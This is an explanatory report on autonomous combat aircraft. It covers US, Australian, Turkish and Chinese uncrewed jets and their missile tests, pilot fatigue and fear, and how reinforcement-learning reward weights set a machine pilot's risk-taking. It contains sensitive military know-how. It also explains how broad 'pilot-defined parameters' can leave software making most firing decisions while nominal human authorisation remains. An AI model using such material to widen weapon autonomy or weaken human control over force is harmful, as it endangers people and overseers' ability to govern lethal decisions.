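# How Autonomous Combat Aircraft Change the Speed, Risks and Doctrine of Air Combat

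## What are autonomous combat aircraft, and what can they do now?

An autonomous combat aircraft is an uncrewed armed aircraft whose software chooses its manoeuvres and some of its tactics within limits that people set. It builds on two older technologies, the drone that a distant crew flies over a radio link and the guided missile that steers itself. By December 2026 the United States had ordered two types into production, and over the previous year or so four uncrewed jets of American, Australian and Turkish design had fired radar-guided missiles in tests. China also flies stealthy uncrewed aircraft, but the one its state media describe in most detail attacks surface targets, and human operators control its flight.

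Air forces want these aircraft partly because they are cheap enough to buy in large numbers. Software also avoids the limits of a fighter pilot, who takes years to train, tires on long missions and can black out in a hard turn. When an uncrewed jet is lost, no one on board dies. These properties also make people uneasy, because it is unclear how fast a fight between such machines would run, what risks commanders would take with them, and how much control a person would keep once fighting began.

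### Who makes which decision

The word "autonomous" covers a wide range of aviation systems, which differ in the decisions they take over from people. An autopilot holds a height and heading or follows a list of points, but has no information about an opponent. A remotely piloted aircraft such as the American MQ-9 Reaper also has an autopilot, but a crew on the ground watches its sensors, picks its targets and releases its weapons. If the link fails, the aircraft can do little more than fly a preset route. A guided missile makes decisions after launch, but the launching side chooses its target, and it cannot return. The AIM-120, the American radar-guided missile in several of the tests below, first flies on target data from the launching side, then switches on its own small radar to find the target and close with it.

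In an autonomous combat aircraft, software called an agent makes the flying and tactical decisions. A person might assign it to guard an area of sky or get into position to attack a particular aircraft. The agent then works out how to turn and climb, how fast to fly, where to point the radar and how far to stay from its teammates.

| | Who steers from second to second | Who plans moves against an opponent | Who picks the target and releases the weapon |
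|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed fighter on autopilot | Autopilot | Pilot | Pilot |
| Remotely piloted aircraft | Distant crew, with an autopilot's help | Distant crew | Distant crew |
| Guided missile after launch | Missile's guidance software | Missile's guidance software, against one target | Whoever launched it |
| Autonomous combat aircraft | Agent | Agent, within set limits | A person, under present US policy |

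The entry at the bottom right is a matter of policy, because no engineering limit prevents software from releasing a missile. An aircraft that waits for a person's approval today could later be set to fire without it. The same aircraft can also move between rows. It can take direct commands for landing, follow waypoints on the way out and have an agent control its manoeuvres when it meets an opponent, which is perhaps why the US Air Force prefers to call its new aircraft "semi-autonomous".

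### An engagement, step by step

An engagement is one encounter between opposing aircraft, from first detection to its outcome. Air forces name its stages differently, but the sequence is roughly detect, identify, decide, manoeuvre, shoot, assess and leave.

Most air combat now happens beyond visual range, so pilots depend on sensors to find the opponent. Radar picks up a distant object, or a receiver picks up the other side's radar. Someone then has to identify the object. Friendly aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded query, and a correct answer identifies a friend. An aircraft that doesn't answer is not necessarily an enemy, because it may be an airliner or a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed. Crews therefore also consider other evidence, such as where the aircraft took off, how it is flying and what its radar emissions look like. The decision to attack depends on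 the orders in force and on geometry. A missile flies farther when it is launched from high altitude at high speed, so the attacker climbs and accelerates first. At long range the missile may fly for a minute or so, and the launching side usually has to keep tracking the target and sending corrections for part of that time. Meanwhile, the opponent may have launched a missile of its own. The attacker then judges whether the shot has worked, often only from a track disappearing from the radar, and turns for home or for another shot.

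Within visual range, the steps overlap. Two aircraft a few kilometres apart turn as tightly as they can to aim a gun or a short-range missile, and each move by one changes the best move for the other. Identification is easier because the pilot can often recognise the aircraft type by eye, but leaving is harder because an aircraft that turns away exposes its tail to the opponent. The pilot must look, decide and manoeuvre again every second or two, under forces several times their body weight.

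An Australian test in 2025 is the clearest public example of an uncrewed aircraft taking some of these steps and leaving others to people. It used the MQ-28A Ghost Bat, which Boeing's Australian arm designed as a "loyal wingman", an uncrewed jet that accompanies crewed aircraft and works under their direction. In Boeing's (2025) account, the MQ-28 took off from a different place than the two crewed aircraft in the test, an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter and an E-7A Wedgetail, an airliner-sized radar aircraft that manages air battles, which also took off separately from each other. An operator aboard the E-7A took charge of the MQ-28 in flight. The Super Hornet identified and tracked the target, a drone with roughly the performance of a fighter, and all three aircraft shared the data. The MQ-28 adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A, fired an AIM-120 and destroyed the target.

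The crewed fighter detected and identified the target, a person in the radar aircraft authorised the attack, and the uncrewed MQ-28 manoeuvred and fired. Boeing calls this an "autonomous weapon engagement", which is a fair description of the manoeuvring and firing but misleading about the decision, since a person made it. The company does not say how much time passed between authorisation and launch, or how much of the repositioning the MQ-28's software planned without human input.

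### Orders, loops and training

That test had a *human in the loop*, so the machine could not carry out the action until a person approved it. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Some ship defences against incoming missiles can work this way, because a missile might arrive before a person could approve each shot. The human is *out of the loop* when the machine selects and attacks targets and nobody is in a position to intervene. These labels apply to particular actions, and most arguments about "autonomy" go wrong by assigning a single label to a whole aircraft. One aircraft can have a person in the loop for firing, on the loop for its route and out of the loop for the movement of its control surfaces.

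All of these arrangements are subject to the *rules of engagement*, a commander's orders on when, where and against whom force may be used. They might allow fire only in self-defence, only inside a given area, or only after two independent means of identification agree. A human pilot applies these rules with judgement, but for an agent somebody has to translate them into conditions that software can check.

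Engineers can write an agent's tactics as explicit rules, but much of the research on air combat uses *reinforcement learning*, which trains software by trial and error. The agent flies a very large number of simulated engagements, and a formula called the reward function scores its behaviour, for example by adding points for getting behind the opponent and subtracting them for flying into the ground. The training procedure adjusts the agent to make high-scoring actions more likely, so nobody has to specify the winning manoeuvre. Agents trained in this way have flown a modified F-16 in mock combat. In announcing its software contracts, the US Air Force has not said how much of the software for the aircraft now entering production comes from such training.

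### The American programme

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is meant to produce a fleet of uncrewed jets that fight alongside crewed fighters. In April 2024 the service picked two companies to build test aircraft for the first batch, Increment 1. General Atomics, known for the Predator and Reaper drones, built the YFQ-42A Vengeance. Anduril, a much younger defence company, built the YFQ-44A Fury. The F stands for fighter, the Q for uncrewed, and the Y for prototype, which is dropped in production, according to GovCon Wire. The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*.

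General Atomics' Vengeance can carry missiles inside its body, which keeps its radar reflection small, while Anduril's Fury has no internal bay and carries its weapons under the wings (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). The Fury was developed from a design for a mock opponent in pilot training, and the Vengeance belongs to a family of drones that share a common core.

The U.S. Air Force made its production decision on 17 June 2026. *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* reports that the service awarded development and production contracts for both aircraft, four months ahead of schedule. Troy Meink, Secretary of the Air Force, spoke of more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade, and the service intends to field about 1,000 eventually. By the end of November, Rogoway had reported a plan for at least 500 Increment 1 aircraft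 by 2032. If the 150 and 500 figures both hold, production may have to rise steeply around 2030. More types may follow. A U.S. Air Force list of announcements shows that a Northrop Grumman prototype was designated the YFQ-48A in December 2025, and that the United States and the Netherlands agreed in April 2026 to acquire prototypes.

The Air Force buys the software that flies the missions separately from the aircraft. It owns a technical standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, that sets how autonomy software connects to an airframe, so in principle any supplier's software can run on any compliant jet. Flight tests in early 2026 put this into practice with software from two companies that had not built the aircraft. Collins Aerospace's software flew the YFQ-42A, and software from Shield AI, which specialises in AI pilots, flew the YFQ-44A, according to the U.S. Air Force's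 *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*.

In June the U.S. Air Force gave production contracts for this software to six companies, then paid three of them (Anduril, Collins and Shield AI) to start the first of two six-month competitive phases. It expects to choose a main supplier by summer 2027, but it can still buy licences from any of the six during the contract's six years. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if a supplier's product meets its users' needs and reflects their feedback.

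The Air Force has ordered the aircraft about a year before it expects to choose the main supplier of the software that will make their tactical decisions. It makes sense to buy the two separately, because airframes last for decades while software ages in months, and tying them together would leave the fleet with old tactics. But nobody can yet say how an FQ-42 will behave in a fight, because that will depend on which supplier's agent it carries, and which version. A flight test of one agent may not show how another would behave. An update could also change the behaviour of the whole fleet without any change to the airframes, and testers would then have to repeat at least some of their work.

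### Four missile shots

Four uncrewed jets fired air-to-air missiles between November 2025 and November 2026. The firings differed in their targets and in how much of the work the jets did themselves.

| Aircraft | Date and missile | Target | What found the target | Who authorised the shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kızılelma (Türkiye) | 29 November 2025, Gökdoğan | Jet-powered drone, hit | Its own radar | Maker does not say |
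| MQ-28A (Australia) | Announced 9 December 2025, AIM-120 | Fighter-class drone, destroyed | Crewed F/A-18F | Operator aboard an E-7A |
| YFQ-44A (US) | Announced 15 July 2026, AIM-120 | Digital | No physical target to find | A human operator, by programme rule |
| YFQ-42A (US) | November 2026, AIM-120 | Digital | No physical target to find | A human operator, by programme rule |

Of the four, the Turkish aircraft, Kızılelma, seems to have done the most on its own. It is a jet made by Baykar, which also makes the TB2 drone that Ukraine used widely. Baykar's *A New Chapter in Aviation History!* (2025) recounts that Kızılelma used its own radar to detect and track a fast target drone off the Black Sea coast near Sinop, then launched a Gökdoğan, a Turkish radar-guided missile, from under its wing and hit the drone directly. Five F-16s flew in formation with it, with the commander of the Turkish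 Air Force aboard one of them. Janes gives the same date as Baykar and identifies the aircraft as the fifth prototype.

It is unclear who gave the order to fire. Turkish Minute's *Turkey's Kizilelma combat drone completes first radar-guided missile strike* (2025) reports Baykar's claim that the aircraft used the missile "independently" against a target outside the operator's line of sight, which implies that there was an operator. "Independently" may only mean that Kızılelma relied on its own radar, whereas the MQ-28 depended on a crewed fighter's. The word is not good evidence that software decided to shoot.

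Both the Turkish and the Australian sides called their test a first, but each claim holds only with its qualifiers. Baykar's is limited to a beyond-visual-range missile fired at a jet-powered target, and Boeing's to an AIM-120 fired by an autonomous aircraft. An American MQ-9 had already destroyed an aerial target in 2017 with an AIM-9, a short-range heat-seeking missile (Militarnyi, *Kizilelma UAV Becomes First to Successfully Use Medium-Range Air-to-Air Missile*). In February 2026 another Turkish company, Roketsan, also claimed a first after a Baykar Akıncı drone shot down a target with a Roketsan munition. Janes compared that claim with the Kızılelma shot three months earlier. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) was more careful and called the MQ-28 "one of the first". Australia has since moved beyond a demonstration, and the department has announced contracts for six operational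 aircraft of an improved version (*Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat*, 2025).

The American shots were a narrower test because they used digital targets, which are simulated aircraft that exist only as data, so the missiles flew towards empty sky. The YFQ-44A fired first, over the Mojave Desert in California. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Air Force Times, 2026) reports that an Air Force spokesperson described its missile as inert, yet General Kenneth Wilsbach, the service's chief of staff, told Breaking Defense (2026) that "it was tracking the target". Both statements can be true if only the warhead was inert and the missile kept its motor and guidance, as is common in tests, though neither the spokesperson nor Wilsbach said so. The YFQ-42A followed in November over the Navy's China Lake range, also in California. *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes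 First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026) describes its AMRAAM, another name for the AIM-120, as live and the release as the first by a CCA from an internal bay.

A shot of this kind can show that the missile leaves the aircraft cleanly, that the data link between them works and that the aircraft carries out its operator's commands. It does not show whether the jet could have found and hit a real opponent. The Turkish and Australian tests offer more evidence on that, but it is still limited, because neither Baykar nor Boeing describes a target that tried to escape, jammed the radar or fired back.

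The American position on authorisation is less firm than it first appears. In its statement on the July shot, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force says that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release one. In the same statement, General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's major weapons programmes, praises the aircraft's ability to "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both can be true if a person approves the attack and the aircraft then carries out the steps that follow, such as reaching a good firing position and releasing the missile at the right moment.

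How much the human decides depends on how wide the parameters are allowed to be. An operator who approves a shot at one identified aircraft in the next ten seconds has made a decision about that aircraft. If the operator approves shots at anything hostile inside a box of airspace for the next half hour, the software makes most of the important decisions, yet the Air Force could still say that a human had authorised every release. The Air Force has not published the limits it uses. It did not say in July where the operator sat or what the operator approved, and Rogoway, reporting the November shot, does not say who authorised it.

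### What is known of the Chinese aircraft

Public knowledge of China's programme comes mainly from state media, manufacturers' displays and photographs, so more is known about the aircraft's shapes than about their software. The best-documented aircraft is the GJ-11, a tailless stealth drone. An air force film made its entry into service public in November 2025, showing it in formation with a J-20 stealth fighter and a J-16D electronic-warfare aircraft. In the state-owned Global Times, *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026) reports that two operators scored a first-round hit in the type's first live-fire strike mission. It adds that operators in a transportable command cabin control the entire flight, in training sessions that typically last more than six hours. On this description, the GJ-11 is closer to a remotely piloted bomber than to the loyal wingman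 that state television calls it, because people fly it and its bay holds air-to-surface weapons.

The Chinese analyst Song Zhongping made much the same distinction in Global Times' *PLA's drone family expands as state media details GJ-11's combat capability* (2026). He separated drones controlled from crewed aircraft from true air-combat drones, which would need highly advanced AI to accompany fighters, and said the latter were still in development and "not yet a reality". State media have little motive to understate the country's progress, which makes the remark somewhat more credible. But Song is a commentator with no stated role in the programmes, and a government can have reasons to keep its best aircraft secret.

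More aircraft are in development. China paraded several wingman and "air superiority" drones in Beijing in September 2025. Around the Zhuhai airshow in December 2026, state television showed two stealth drones with undisclosed designations, as Liang (2026) reported in *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention*. The state aircraft maker AVIC has exhibited a light fighter in crewed and uncrewed versions, so far only as models, according to Fan and Liang (2026) in *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept designed for both manned, unmanned operations*.

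The FH-97A is further along. Newdick (2026), in *China's FH-97A Loyal Wingman Drone Reappears As A Real Aircraft*, describes images of it taking off from a runway, four years after its maker, Feihong, first showed it as a display model. He also notes air force insignia on the fuselage in photographs from the show. Feihong says the aircraft can carry out target detection and engagement by itself once a human operator has authorised the action. This is close to General White's account of the American jets, except that detection appears to come after the approval. If the wording is exact, the operator would be authorising an attack on something the aircraft has not yet found. The wording may only be loose phrasing in a sales pitch, and Newdick reports no missile test that would settle the question.

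## What do fatigue and fear do to a pilot in combat?

Fighter pilots get tired, can faint and want to survive. Replacing them with software removes several weaknesses, but also at least one useful habit, leaving a fight that is going badly. Researchers know the physical limits fairly precisely because they can spin volunteers in a centrifuge or keep them awake all night. They cannot ethically recreate the fear of dying in combat, so the evidence on fear comes mostly from war records and disputed cases.

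### G-forces and consciousness

In a tight turn, acceleration presses the pilot into the seat and blood sinks towards the legs. This acceleration is measured in g, where 1 g corresponds to normal weight, and many modern fighters can pull 9 g. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review by Canadian military and university researchers, reports that without protection, many people cannot keep enough blood flowing to the brain above about 4 to 5 g. Their vision greys, then goes black, and then they pass out.

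In *The +Gz-induced loss of consciousness curve*, Whinnery and Forster (2013) analysed 888 cases in which g-forces made people lose consciousness in American military centrifuges between 1978 and 1992. When the load rose by at least 1 g per second, people lost consciousness after 9.1 seconds on average. Nobody did so in under five seconds, and a still faster rise did not shorten the time, apparently because the brain can work for a few seconds without an adequate blood supply. When the load rose by less than 0.2 g per second, the average was 74 seconds. The sample includes only people who lost consciousness, some with protective equipment and some without, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely this is to happen.

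Chan and colleagues cite measurements in which performance began to fall about 7.4 seconds before loss of consciousness and stayed impaired for an average of 56 seconds afterwards. In a dogfight, that much confusion will often be fatal. If a pilot loses consciousness after the average nine seconds, impairment would begin within about two seconds of a hard pull, although the figures come from different experiments.

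Blackouts also happen outside the laboratory. *From G tolerance to physiological state monitoring* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) brings together surveys in which 14.8% of 809 aircrew in Britain, 8.2% of 594 in China and 9% of 65 in Australia reported having passed out from g-forces. Nearly all the Australians had noticed disturbed vision or thinking. These figures may be too low because the surveys could not include pilots who blacked out and died in a crash.

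Pilots protect themselves against high g-forces by wearing inflatable suits, breathing pressurised air and tensing their muscles. Some fighters also have software that pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground, so automation already takes over from an unconscious pilot in that one situation. An uncrewed jet needs none of this protection, but the strength of its airframe still limits how hard it can manoeuvre, and that limit may or may not be higher than a pilot's.

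The inner ear cannot reliably distinguish acceleration from tilt, so a pilot in cloud or darkness may feel level while the aircraft is banking. According to estimates in Chan and colleagues' review, this kind of disorientation accounts for 20–38% of fatal military flying accidents worldwide.

### Reactions and attention

A person who only has to press a button when a light comes on takes roughly a fifth to a quarter of a second, which psychologists call simple reaction time. Choice reaction time is longer, because each signal calls for a different response. In the early 1950s the psychologists William Hick and Ray Hyman showed that it grows with the logarithm of the number of possible signals:

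reaction time ≈ a + b × log₂(n)

Here *n* is the number of equally likely signals, *a* is the time to respond to a single signal, and *b* is the time added whenever *n* doubles, often around 0.15 seconds. If *a* is 0.2 seconds and *b* is 0.15 seconds, a choice among eight signals takes about 0.65 seconds.

Pilots in combat take longer to respond than these figures suggest. Laboratory tests use an unmistakable signal and a short list of responses, whereas a pilot has to find the signal among radar tracks, radio calls and helmet symbols, and then decide what it means. This can take many times longer than the reaction itself. Experience helps a good deal, because experts match what they see to familiar patterns and act without working through the options. However, Chan and colleagues warn that this advantage may shrink in new situations, such as when an automated system behaves unexpectedly.

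Under heavy load, pilots tend to protect the main task by dropping the others, an effect known as attentional tunnelling. A pilot chasing one aircraft may keep flying well but lose track of a second. This is dangerous because nothing looks wrong to the pilot or to anyone watching. Chan and colleagues cite research in which military personnel performed measurably worse while still rating their awareness as adequate. Physiological measurements are not a reliable way to detect the problem either. In an F-16 simulator study with 14 experienced pilots, brain activity, heart rate and skin measurements together explained only 2.2% of the variation in how hard the pilots said they were working.

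Stress doesn't narrow an autonomous agent's attention, but the agent can still miss things because its sensors have limits and its training may never have covered the situation.

### Sleep, crew rest and stimulants

Fatigue mostly reduces alertness, and does so before it impairs reasoning. Chan and colleagues describe pilots on long sorties who can still carry out complex tasks when fully engaged but miss cues during dull stretches, with vigilance falling sharply at around seven hours. Time awake also matters. *Fatigue in Aviation* (Wingelaar-Jagt, Wingelaar and colleagues, 2021) reports an American investigation in which crews who had been awake for more than 13 hours made 40% more errors than crews awake for about five. Most of the extra errors were omissions, though some were poor tactical decisions.

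Fatigue played a part in about 4% of all US Air Force mishaps over nearly 15 years, but in 24% of the most serious class. Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues caution that investigators may look harder for human causes after a bad crash.

Air forces try to limit fatigue with crew-rest rules. The US Air Force has long required 12 hours off duty before a flying duty period, including the chance for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep, and it normally limits the duty period in a single-seat aircraft to 12 hours. Commanders can waive these limits when operations demand it, which is when crews are most tired. Crews may also sleep badly even when they have time to rest. In one military survey that Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues cite, 64.5% of respondents slept well at home, but only 26.3% did so in the field.

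The remaining option is drugs. *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers* (Wingelaar-Jagt, Bottenheft et al., 2022) describes a Dutch air force trial of two drugs on 32 of its own staff, 21 of them pilots. On three separate nights, after about 17 hours awake, each volunteer took 200 mg of modafinil (a prescription drug that promotes wakefulness), 300 mg of caffeine or a placebo. They then repeated two ten-minute tests until eight in the morning. In one, they reacted to a red signal that appeared at irregular intervals. In the other, they steered a dot with a joystick while watching for a hexagon among squares and diamonds.

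Modafinil and caffeine both reduced the effects of fatigue. Compared with placebo, simple reactions improved from two hours after the dose and performance on the double task from about four hours. At eight hours, modafinil was still better than caffeine at improving simple reactions and reducing how sleepy people felt. Neither drug significantly changed steering accuracy. The volunteers correctly guessed which capsule they had taken 57% of the time, compared with about a third expected by chance. Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues conclude that the blinding held, but people who suspect they have taken a stimulant may well rate themselves as more awake, so the reaction times are better evidence than the sleepiness scores.

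*Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* (Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benefit also varies from person to person, and that these differences are stable. The Dutch trial did not test judgement, so a pill that helps tired pilots notice a flash on the ground may not help them work out who is firing.

### Fear, rivalry and the decision to break off

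Fear makes these problems worse. It narrows attention further and makes people more likely to accept the first explanation that fits the danger they expect. But it also gives a pilot a reason to turn for home when the aircraft is damaged, the fuel is low or the opponent has the better position. During the Second World War, some German pilots who wanted to avoid combat reported engine trouble or a fault in their oxygen supply. By contrast, the German ace Heinz Knoke took off in 1943 with a broken spar in his aircraft, against his inspector's warnings, because he had seen American bombers overhead. He shot one down and crash-landed.

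Both examples come from *Killer Incentives* (Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2021), an economic study of what happened when public praise pushed pilots to take more risk. Its monthly data cover 5,081 German daytime fighter pilots who claimed at least one victory between 1939 and 1945. The German armed forces' daily bulletin, broadcast on the radio and printed in the press, occasionally named a pilot for his victories, and Ager and colleagues looked at what his former comrades did next.

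Ager and colleagues looked at *former* comrades because pilots in the same squadron share the same weather, enemy and tactics, so their results rise and fall together even when the bulletin names no one. A man who had once flown with the honoured pilot and since moved to another squadron shares much less of that. As a further check, they matched 72 real mentions with "placebo" mentions, months when the bulletin could have named a pilot with a similar record but did not, and compared the former comrades of both groups. The results below split those comrades by their earlier victory rate.

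| After a former comrade's mention | Bottom 80% of pilots | Top 20% of pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Average victories per month in the sample | 0.50 | 2.41 |
| Extra victories per month | 0.23 | 1.01 |
| Change in the monthly risk of leaving the records | +164% | +82%, but too imprecise to distinguish from no change |

Ager and colleagues could confirm the deaths of 2,724, or about two-thirds, of the 4,109 pilots who disappeared from the data before the war ended. Many of the rest were prisoners, missing or badly wounded.

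In their summary, the best pilots mainly scored more while average pilots mainly died more. The table supports a slightly weaker claim. Both groups' victories rose by about the same proportion, between 40% and 50%, but average pilots' risk of dying rose more than three times as much as their victories did. The top pilots' risk may also have risen, but there were too few of them to tell.

Pilots changed both how often and how they fought. In the surviving logbooks of 14 men with a mentioned comrade, combat flights at first rose from 50–60% of all flights to more than 75%. In the main data, the risk of loss per day with a victory rose by more than five percentage points. Ager and colleagues interpret this increase as pilots pursuing harder and more dangerous victories, which could mean attacking from a poor position or staying for a second kill instead of going home.

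This study examined rivalry and did not measure fear, which is a different motive. Still, the results suggest that an average pilot's ordinary caution had some value, because when rivalry overrode it, losses rose far more than victories. An autonomous agent has no such caution unless its designers create a substitute through the scores it receives in training.

### The bombing at Tarnak Farm

One friendly-fire case involved tiredness, a stimulant and a claim of self-defence. On the night of 17 April 2002, Majors Harry Schmidt and William Umbach of the US Air National Guard were flying F-16s back from a long patrol over Afghanistan when they saw gunfire on the ground near Kandahar. It came from Canadian soldiers on a training exercise at Tarnak Farm. Schmidt asked for permission to fire his cannon, and the controller told him to hold fire. He then announced that he was attacking in self-defence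 and dropped a 500-pound laser-guided bomb, which killed four Canadians and injured eight.

Both pilots had taken dextroamphetamine, a stimulant that the Air Force issued as "go pills". Their lawyers argued that the drug might have impaired the pilots' judgement, that the Air Force had pressed pilots to take it, and that nobody had told the two men about the exercise. The Air Force answered that the pills were voluntary and had a long record of safe use. American investigators blamed a failure of flight discipline. The Air Force charged both men with manslaughter but later dropped those charges. Umbach received a reprimand and retired. In 2004 a general found Schmidt guilty of dereliction of duty and fined him. The general wrote in his reprimand that Schmidt had closed on the supposed threat when he should have moved away from it.

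It is hard to say how much the pills mattered. The Dutch trial tested modafinil and caffeine, so it is not direct evidence about dextroamphetamine, and an earlier review by Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues found that the effects of such drugs on military flying are not always clear. Fatigue is a more plausible contributor, given the hour and the length of the mission. But tired pilots typically miss things, and Schmidt saw the gunfire and, as far as the radio record shows, heard the instruction. He misjudged what the gunfire meant and what it entitled him to do.

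The two sides disagree about the pilot's state of mind. If he sincerely believed that the guns were aimed at him and Umbach, fear for their lives led him to cut short a check that would have saved four people. If the general was right, he used self-defence as an excuse. In either case, the risk to the men in the cockpits made it possible to attack without waiting for clearance. But an uncrewed aircraft would also have lacked the missing information about the exercise.

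### Arkin's argument for holding fire

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues for armed robots partly because of how fear and stress affect people in combat. His first reason is that a machine does not have to protect itself when it is unsure of a target, so it has no need to fire before identifying it. A commander can even sacrifice the machine. Arkin adds that designers can leave out anger and fear, and that a machine need not fall into "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already expect. His example is the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

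A small calculation, which is not Arkin's own, shows how the first reason works. Let *p* be the probability that a contact is hostile, *L* the harm from holding fire if it is, and *W* the harm from firing if it is not. Firing then does less expected harm than waiting when

p > W / (W + L)

A pilot who weighs his own death (*L*) as heavily as wrongly killing someone else (*W*) should fire once the contact is more likely hostile than not. If only an uncrewed jet is at risk, and its loss counts for a tenth as much, the probability that the contact is hostile should be above about 91% before the jet fires, so it can wait for better evidence.

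The argument can also be challenged on the value of *L*, which someone has to choose and which is rarely just the price of the aircraft. An uncrewed jet that escorts a crewed fighter has a pilot to protect, which lowers the threshold again. A commander who is short of aircraft may also lower it. The argument therefore shows that a machine could be more patient, but not that anyone will build or use it that way.

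Waiting helps only if it brings new information. At long range, another half-minute of radar tracking may reveal nothing about who is in the other aircraft. Waiting also doesn't help when the software wrongly puts the probability at 99%, because that will clear any sensible threshold. Arkin concedes much of this. He calls his own work very preliminary and lists "daunting problems", including turning the laws of war into something a machine can reason with and telling combatants from civilians.

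Remote control already gives most of this benefit, which is the objection to Arkin's argument that I find hardest to answer. A Reaper's crew are in no danger, so they too can hold fire without risking their lives. Yet Arkin notes well-documented abuses of the Predator and Reaper with a human operator directly in charge, so removing the danger evidently did not end the wrongful use of force. His evidence on human failings, such as the roughly 10% of American soldiers and Marines in Iraq who reported mistreating civilians or their property, also comes from ground troops, so we can infer little from it about fighter pilots.

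A machine can hold fire because it has no fear of being destroyed, but for the same reason it could also press an attack that a frightened pilot would abandon, so the absence of fear does not favour restraint over aggression.

### The people who remain

Uncrewed aircraft still depend on people who get tired. Mechanics work through the night, including the hours between about two and six in the morning when alertness is lowest, and their mistakes can bring down an aircraft. Jet noise also harms them. Chan and colleagues report that ground staff are even more vulnerable to hearing damage than fighter pilots.

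Remote supervisors avoid the g-forces but still work long hours. The GJ-11's operators train in six-hour sessions, close to the point at which vigilance fell sharply in pilots on long sorties. Better automation may make fatigue harder to manage in one respect, because a tired supervisor has little to keep them awake when the screen is quiet, and then has to understand a complicated situation at short notice. The resulting errors are a problem for any scheme of human control.

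Commanders and supervisors also still have reason to fear losing their careers or being prosecuted. After Tarnak Farm, the blame fell mainly on the two pilots. With nobody aboard, it would presumably fall on whoever approved the shot or set the software's limits. That could make an officer slower to approve a doubtful attack, or quicker if the officer expects to be blamed for a crewed fighter lost while an armed escort waited for permission to fire.

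## How does a machine pilot come to take more or less risk?

An agent has no fear of being shot down. How much risk it takes, and when it breaks off a fight, depends on the reward function that scored its behaviour in training, the opponents it practised against and the limits its designers put on its flying. These factors affect its risk-taking even if nobody involved thought of them that way. A designer who changes one number to speed up training may also change how readily the agent sacrifices its own aircraft to destroy the opponent's.

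### The price of a lost aircraft

Reward functions for air combat usually add points for destroying the opponent and subtract them for being destroyed. *Light Aircraft Game* (2025) describes a simulator in which a machine pilot gains 200 points for a kill and loses 200 for being shot down or crashing.

Suppose an attack has probability *p* of destroying the opponent and probability *q* of losing the agent's own aircraft, and that breaking off scores zero. If a kill earns *K* points and a loss costs *L*, the attack pays on average when

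p × K > q × L

With *K* and *L* both at 200, the agent breaks even at one loss per kill. If the designers halve the penalty *L* to 100, it breaks even at two. The table applies this to four attacks with invented probabilities.

| Attack | Chance of a kill | Chance of being lost | Average score, loss costs 200 | Average score, loss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From behind | 60% | 10% | +100 | +110 |
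| From the side | 40% | 30% | +20 | +50 |
| Head-on | 40% | 60% | −40 | +20 |
| Outnumbered | 20% | 50% | −60 | −10 |

Halving the penalty makes the head-on attack worthwhile, even though it loses three aircraft for every two kills. The agent does not calculate this in flight, because training has already shaped its behavior around the ratio of *K* to *L*. Doubling both *K* and *L* would leave these choices unchanged.

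Designers choose quite different ratios of penalty to reward. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent whose designers deliberately made the penalties, including the one for being destroyed, outweigh the reward for a kill. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) varied the reward with the type of attack. Their simulated fighters lose 5 points when shot down and gain 1 to 10 for a kill, with the most for an attack from directly behind. By the arithmetic above, an agent could lose two aircraft per kill at the top of that scale without a net loss of points, but only one aircraft per five kills at the bottom.

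These numbers often come from trial and error. The reward in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) combines the result of the fight, tactical position and missile avoidance, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 that the designers "chose empirically". This is normal in research, where the aim is an agent that learns well. In a real weapon, an engineer tuning the weights for a good win rate could also be deciding how many aircraft an air force is willing to lose for each kill.

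Average scores also hide how bad the worst outcomes are. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) describes a training method, not specific to air combat, that maximises the average of the worst outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk. Suppose an attack has a 70% chance of a kill, scored at +200 points, and a 30% chance of a loss, scored at -200. Its average score is +80, so an ordinary agent would attack. The worst quarter of its outcomes are all losses, so an agent that considered only that quarter would break off. Operators can adjust this caution after deployment without retraining the agent, so a commander could vary its behaviour between missions.

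### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The agent that won the best-known public dogfighting contest between a human pilot and a machine took risks that no air force allows in training.

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 to test whether software could learn to dogfight. The trials prepared for its Air Combat Evolution programme, which was to move such software into real aircraft. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) gives the organisers' account. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator around JSBSim, open-source software that models how an aircraft flies. DARPA picked eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. Heron, which won, had only about 30 employees, according to The War Zone's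 *AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (2020).

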